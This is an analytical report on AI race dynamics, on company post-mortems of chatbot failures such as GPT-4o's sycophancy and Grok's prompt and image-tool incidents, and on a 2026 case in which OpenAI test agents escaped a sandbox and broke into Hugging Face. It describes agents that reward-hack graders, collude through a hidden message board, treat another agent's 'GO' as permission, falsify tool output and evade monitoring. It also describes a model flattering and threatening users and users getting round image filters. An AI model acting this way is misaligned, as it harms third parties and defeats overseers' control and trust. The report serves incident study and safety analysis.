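These figures are much less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make that choice rational. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, could explain this assumed behaviour.

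The breakdown is still useful for analyzing incidents because it separates motives that people usually lump together. The contest for the prize is race pressure in the strict sense, while impatience is closer to ordinary pressure for early revenue. The problem of ignoring danger to others would remain even if no company cared about coming first.

The two models also differ on how much one cautious company can slow its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partially, and that under some ways of dividing the prize they may not slow down at all.

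### A laboratory race

Many experts believe that racing is dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, and the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. These ratings are opinions, and few people have directly tested whether racing reduces safety.

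For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice and position. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

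If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied. A player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

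These rules strongly reward being slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, with the maximum risk at 90 percent, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the race at a 10 percent risk of a setback and earns 99 points on average. Choosing Unsafe every time also wins, but the setback is so likely that the average falls to 12 points.

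| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0 percent |
| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4 percent |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which people chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But they ran this version after the other two had finished, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

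The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. Some of this may not be a response to the rival, because two players who both prefer Unsafe will appear to copy each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.9. In an analysis that allowed each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the factor was only 1.3, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

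The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need replication before anyone relies on them.

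Everyone in the experiment played against a rival, so the results show how people behaved in a race but not whether racing made them less safe. Some players may have chosen Unsafe for the immediate money, because it paid 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. A version with the same payments and risks but no opponent would separate this motive from race pressure.

### Competition that rewards safety

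All these games treat safety as a cost, but customers want products that work. A business that finds its AI assistant inventing refunds can switch to another supplier, and a developer with a reputation for failures will find it harder to sell its products. If courts make developers pay for the damage they cause, developers also have a financial reason to avoid harming people who aren't their customers.

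Suppose, in Armstrong's model, that customers' preference for reliable products makes up for half the ground a team loses by being safe. A team's score is then its capability minus half its safety, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 0.50 to zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 0.67 to 0.42 when everyone knows everyone's. If customers' preference made up for all the lost ground, the teams would take complete precautions and the race would do no harm.

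*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has already made AI models better aligned. Its main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour in realistic conversations with a model, which a second model then scores. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025 while models became more capable, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies find out what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, slowing down would mean learning less about safety.

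The trend is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, under which alignment should have worsened as competition intensified. It does not show that competition caused the improvement. xAI was in the same race, yet Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Better tools could also have improved the scores without competition. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become more powerful.

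Customers can only reward the kinds of safety they notice. They will find out if an assistant misstates their bank balance, but not if the developer skipped a test for a dangerous behaviour that has never appeared in use. Automated audits could show customers these hidden faults if developers publish comparable results. Companies might then compete to raise their scores without improving behaviour outside the audit, which would be a form of reward hacking.

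Liability can apply to harms that customers don't see. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it works well alongside sharing the winner's prize, since liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and sharing the prize makes winning less valuable. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which are the subject of most of the race models.

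### From a game to a company

A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Armstrong's, for example, shows that a company can cut safety work it knows to be valuable without being stupid or malicious. But it doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has measured a real company's enmity toward its rivals or how far it falls behind them by running another month of tests.

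The players in these games also choose their level of safety knowingly. A real company may not know how safe its product is, and its staff may disagree about it. If Vaughan is right about NASA, standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. No player in the models forgets to run a test or misreads the result, so a theorist who looks only at incentives will tend to attribute incidents to race pressure when incompetence caused them.

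Unlike an AI company, the participants in the laboratory race also made quick decisions alone, for a prize of £2, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A company may be more careful than the participants were, because its engineers can object and its lawyers can delay a launch. But it may also be less careful, since other people bear much of the damage if its product fails.

Researchers could check some of the models' predictions against companies' testing records, looking for two patterns that ordinary revenue pressure would not produce. If Armstrong's model describes the industry, a leading company should test less when a rival is close behind and more when its lead grows. If the pattern in the laboratory race is real, a company should cut its tests after seeing a rival cut corners, even if the gap between them hasn't changed.

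## Company post-mortems of chatbot failures

Companies rarely show outsiders their testing records, but after an embarrassing failure some publish a post-mortem that explains what happened and why. Because companies write these accounts about themselves, they are best read alongside whatever reporters and regulators found out later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them too much. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

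OpenAI first attributed GPT‑4o's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback", in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Willison wrote, in a 2025 piece of the same title, that it reminded him of a good post-mortem for a software outage.

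OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

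OpenAI's new version did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Managers chose to rely on the good test results over the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

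Later reporting suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning about sycophancy than its own account describes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that A/B testers preferred the answers of the April version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily, a measure the product team had come to rely on. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports, but the company's account, in which testers had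 an uneasy feeling, describes a milder lapse than overruling a team that had named the problem.

### Would a test have stopped the launch?

A known type of test would have detected the model's sycophancy. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. In a simple version, a tester asks each factual question twice, once while stating a wrong opinion, and counts how often the model changes its answer to match.

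A bad score might not have changed the decision. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts) mostly to track progress, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. Stronger evidence comes from what the company did after withdrawing HH, when it went back to a March version called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. So OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic and still made it the default for hundreds of millions of people. In its post-mortem, the company described GG as having "more balanced responses".

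OpenAI replaced HH within about five days, but this did nothing about the flattery that HH shared with GG. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use too briefly to account for most of these cases. Read alone, the post-mortem gives the impression that the problem began on 25 April and ended with the rollback.

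### Why training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI could have prevented the sudden increase in sycophancy in April by leaving out the thumbs-up signal or giving it less weight. Preventing sycophancy altogether is harder, because models are trained on human approval and people tend to approve of sycophantic answers.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers with high predicted reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to those preferences rather than to errors in learning them. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference more closely.

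A short calculation shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the model giving A rather than B by

(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

β measures how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour, so a smaller β allows more change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of raters prefer an agreeable falsehood to an unwelcome truth, and that the original model chooses the falsehood 10 percent of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5, and the model gives it 14 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives it 87 percent of the time. Both increases occur without a coding error or a skipped test.

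*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also derives a correction to the reward and proves that it is the best one under the paper's assumptions, which include unlimited data and perfect optimisation, neither of which exists in real training. A developer also has to recognise sycophancy to penalise it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a model trained not to flatter might learn only to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious". Adler wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should definitely have had a sycophancy test, but he thought its absence was "only part of the story".

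OpenAI's attempt to reduce flattery partly succeeded, and it is the best evidence of how hard the problem is to fix. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The size of the improvement after four months of work suggests that current methods can reduce everyday flattery.

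Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Sycophancy is hard to remove partly for commercial reasons. People return to a chatbot that praises them, so a company that judges its product by how often people return has an incentive to keep the praise. Adding a sycophancy test to the launch process doesn't remove that incentive.

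### Grok's prompt changes

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

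Early on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had circumvented its code review for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts and add more checks, and The Decoder reported plans for stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

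Both Grok episodes were almost entirely failures of developer practice. Grok followed its instructions, so its behavior is not evidence that alignment is hard. Software companies routinely configure their systems to reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. This takes little effort, and xAI had a specific reason to do it after the February episode.

On the night of 7 July, less than eight weeks after those promises, Grok began posting antisemitic comments, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to surrounding code that had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Testing the updated bot on a few hundred ordinary posts would probably have exposed the fault, since users ran into it so soon. A monitoring team with the power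 to switch Grok off should have stopped the posts much sooner.

Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later, Maginative reported, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). These causes are compatible. A bad instruction does more damage in a model that has learned hateful material from its training data, so deleting old code fixes only part of the problem.

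The next fault supports the view that the stale prompt was not the only problem. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 15 July, xAI said that when users asked for the surname of its new model, Grok 4, which had none, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and tried to match that. No rogue employee had told it to do either. This is a small piece of evidence that developers cannot foresee what a model will infer about itself, though xAI responded by changing the prompts again.

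### Grok's image editor

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

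The most detailed official findings are in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), PIPEDA being Canada's privacy law for businesses. The Commissioner found that neither company had adequately assessed the risks. X had assessed an older image model and did not update the assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account merely another way to use existing services. But the account posts its pictures publicly by default, and most of the reported abuse involved it. xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and never considered that many users might try to make them.

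The commissioner concluded that the companies could have offered a less invasive tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits" by adding robust safeguards before launch. Such measures nearly meet the definition of a known safeguard. Some of the reasoning could be criticized as hindsight, since the commissioner inferred that the existing safeguards were inadequate because they failed.

Evidence from before the launch is harder to dismiss. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images. A person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. X's filters looked for child abuse material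 by matching pictures against a database of known images, which doesn't automatically catch newly generated ones. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, and safety staff at X struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI.

The companies were slow to contain the incident. They started their crisis protocol on 28 December, but xAI did not block such requests to @Grok until 8 January, or on its other services until 14 January. One of the 8 January measures, restricting image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, required no research. X later told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but did not give the original number. In its updated assessment, X also wrote that the incident was evidence of "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but the commissioner disagreed.

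Blocking every such image is harder. Users got round the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". In June 2026, sexual deepfakes of celebrities were still available on Grok's website and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). However, xAI could have kept people from editing photographs of strangers until its filters worked. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient, and they declined. The remaining leaks are some evidence of how hard it is to build a filter that determined users cannot beat, but the millions of images in the first fortnight resulted mainly from a decision to launch without one.

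Other regulators have been slower to reach findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the UK communications regulator opened a case in January, narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, and had still reached no conclusion on those duties. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so its inquiry covers the platform but not the developer. The European Commission announced its own case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That case was still pending in December, when Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

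### Bing in 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited people to five exchanges per session and fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. These limits were a simple way to contain the problem, and Microsoft could have imposed them at launch.

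Earlier trials had produced a warning. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and said that the Indian trials had informed its work. However, a reader's comment on AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter quotes an apparent Microsoft insider who said the hostility was "a genuine surprise" after a year of trials without a single such complaint. If both the forum complaint and the insider's account are authentic, the people building the product had not seen a complaint posted on Microsoft's own website.

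Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI. Madhyamam Online, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft denied using GPT-4 in the Indian trials before confirming it. Microsoft's public explanations did not mention that it had skipped the approval, and outsiders learned of this from journalists.

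### What companies prefer to admit

OpenAI's second post is more credible than most because in it the company admitted things that made it look worse, including that testers had objected, which nobody outside could have known. Other details came out only through reporters, including the importance of daily return visits and the reason for keeping GG. Staff also offered partial explanations at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that one model designer blamed the system prompt, while the head of model behaviour said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

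A process error is usually the easiest fault for a company to admit, because it can be dated and fixed, and it implies that the product is otherwise sound. xAI blamed process errors for its chatbot's failures in February, May and July 2025, though its own chief executive contradicted the third explanation. In July, xAI had just launched Grok 4, and a deeper flaw would have been worse news.

A company facing legal liability may instead prefer to call the problem hard, because admitting that it neglected an affordable check comes close to admitting negligence. Before the Canadian commissioner, X and xAI attributed the images to "adversarial users" and said that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. By June 2026, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. After the parents of a teenager who had killed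 himself sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Both problems are real, but a developer's claim that a problem is hard deserves more suspicion when a court may soon ask why the developer did not solve it.

None of the companies' explanations described here blames competitive pressure, but this is very weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a company would blame race pressure 5 percent of the time when it caused a failure, and never when it didn't. If the probability that race pressure caused a failure was 50 percent beforehand, the company's silence would lower it only to about 49 percent.

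### Which failures involved rivals

The February and May episodes at xAI show only weak internal processes, since there is no sign that a deadline contributed to either. The July failure came days before the launch of Grok 4, which may point to deadline pressure, but no public evidence connects the faulty update to the launch.

Competition played a more visible part in the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular, championed a measure called "user active seconds", and resented that Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app rankings. Vergnolle attributes the missing safeguards partly to speed. But Musk had wanted an edgier chatbot than his rivals' from the beginning, and might have chosen loose rules even with less competition. After the scandal, Grok rose into the top ten on Apple's app store, and its average daily downloads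 in the first 19 days of January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. Competitors would have seen little commercial penalty for the failure in those figures.

For the GPT-4o update, the evidence points to growth targets and a weak launch process. OpenAI ran its usual tests in full but gave too much weight to the ones that measured popularity, and nobody has produced a message from April that gives a rival's release as the reason. Race pressure appears in the record six months later, in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. By then OpenAI had sycophancy tests, and the pressure was on its decision about how warm the chatbot should be.

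Bing's launch had the clearest competitive setting. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the launch audience that a race was starting. Competition could explain why Microsoft released the product in February without a limit on conversation length. But the earlier Indian trials had no reliable way to alert engineers to a threat, and competition cannot explain that, because the complaint on the support forum was posted a week before ChatGPT's public release.

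## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment built for the test), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did this without being told to, while looking for ways to pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

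The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release, drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

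On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). California sued the company in November. These sources contain far more information about what staff knew, and when, than any of the chatbot post-mortems.

### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble began in training. OpenAI's agents could install software through an internal package service, and in May some of them started leaving notes for one another there, although OpenAI had not meant them to communicate. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI's report gives this record of what its staff noticed:

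| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity knocked out the package service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests |
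| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alarm went off about activity on OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the tests that day and made the link to Hugging Face the next |

The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. They treated the outage as a break-in to one service. If they had known that supposedly separate agents had spent weeks trading ways around the network limits, they would have had good reason to doubt that blocking the known routes was enough. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart, and later on 8 July they set up a new message board.

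OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. The alarm on 19 July concerned separate activity, and investigators discovered the link to Hugging Face only when they found its login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry, so it might eventually have identified the source itself.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much blame this deserves. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", conceding that somebody made a mistake and not only that an earlier response was possible.

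The decision of 27 June to let the test run is hard to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight, because the responders already knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network. But Perrow's question about the stalled memo at Babcock & Wilcox is fair here too: what else was competing for their attention? Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm they set off can look like a sign that the test is working as intended. OpenAI's report does not give the number of such alarms that month or how many proved harmless.

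Staff may also have grown used to escapes. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an interview in which an OpenAI employee told the journalist Harry Booth, soon after the attack, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits what the responders did on 27 June.

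### What training had rewarded

Some of OpenAI's agents had earned rewards in training by cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, got the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent touched on whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." In another task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the site had no control for this. The agent took over the machine, changed the time that way and received a reward for this as well.

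After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records with monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common over the training runs behind the July attack. The overall rate of forbidden communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI had tuned the monitors to find the kind of behaviour seen in July, which may have raised the totals. The tuning is less likely to explain the upward trend, since it should have affected early and late training alike.

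Impossible tasks made things worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the people who built the test had warned that some might have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI gave some agents much larger budgets than its customers get.

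Deleting the unsolved tasks would have removed much of the temptation, but a test of the most a model can do needs tasks that no earlier model has solved, and a very hard task looks the same as an impossible one from the outside. OpenAI also says that faulty set-ups are hard to avoid across training runs of this size. Developers can't assume that agents will be able to solve every task, so they need agents that stop or ask for help when they can't.

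METR and Redwood's findings suggest that frustration only partly explains the agents' behavior. Greenblatt reports that within four hours, agents had a general method for producing ExploitGym's flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Many then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

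The agents carried on after they had an answer because they were trying to satisfy a grader whose rules they had misunderstood. An agent that had only run out of honest options should have stopped there. One would expect the agents' behavior from training that rewards them for whatever the grader accepts, and it is the incident's strongest evidence that the technical problem is real.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them could tell where the limits were. One declined to take part because the attack was "clearly unethical". Another called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued. A third did not run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Teaching the models what is forbidden would not have been enough here, because they could already state it.

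### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had deliberately turned off some protections, such as the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because they would have made a test of hacking ability useless. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agent worse at hacking. OpenAI was already running such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

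OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident and built the paging system afterwards. A page also helps only if somebody stops the test. An alarm reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the test continued.

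Another safeguard would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI's products come with a system prompt that tells agents to stay within bounds, and with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them. The agents in the July tests had only light, generic instructions. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with its production prompt and harness, and reports that the agents' tendency to attack outside their assigned targets "can drop over 100x". The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. Telling the agents to stay inside the sandbox would also have been compatible with the test, since it need not discourage them from attacking their assigned targets.

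A hundredfold drop sounds like a cure, but a large test can still go wrong after one. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each agent has a 10 percent chance of attacking outside systems, independently of the others, and that 1,200 agents take part. About 120 of them will attack. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, the expected number is 1.2, and the probability that at least one attacks is still about 70 percent:

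1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

With a shared message board, one agent may be enough, because it can pass its method to the rest. The prompt would have made the incident smaller and perhaps prevented it, but it would not have removed the tendency that training had strengthened. In OpenAI's experiments, that tendency came back whenever the prompt was absent.

The sandbox is a mixed case. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service, so OpenAI could not have patched them beforehand. But Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that an environment connected to a service for downloading packages was never truly sealed. The agents also shared one set of login details for the service, which let them read each other's notes without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI says it cut off the agents' outbound connections and blocked their access to the package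 service on 20 July, and later removed the service from that environment. These steps hindered research, but they required no new technique, and OpenAI could have taken them on 5 July.

### Rare accident, weak engineering or bad training

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. These factors were connected. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist, so when they could not solve their tasks they looked for other routes, and that search produced the message board. Something similar had already happened on 26 May, when agents in unrelated research used other people's login details to write to Hugging Face's site.

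OpenAI had published its own warning two days before the break-in. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. According to the card, the model had used login details without permission and took serious unwanted actions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspected that greater persistence partly explained the model's cheating and fabricated results, though it described the overall rates as low. It is therefore hard to defend calling such behavior unexpected, even if it may be rare in any single run.

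In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar argues that the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and that most commentators have looked for the cause in the wrong place. He would examine the harness first, because a model can do nothing without the tools its harness provides. His main complaints are that the agents could falsify parts of the record of their own actions, which basic security practice forbids, and that nobody was properly watching the sandbox's network traffic, though any experienced operations engineer would insist on doing so.

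The first complaint is partly right. METR and Redwood found deliberately falsified tool output in more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the examples they saw were obvious tests of the technique. They did not see agents succeed in editing the original logs, and OpenAI also reports that its graders' and monitors' logs stayed intact. Falsified output is compatible with intact logs if the logs accurately recorded output that was already false. The second complaint does not account for the events of 27 June, when monitoring raised an alarm and staff decided it did not matter, so better network monitoring would have sent more alarms to the same people.

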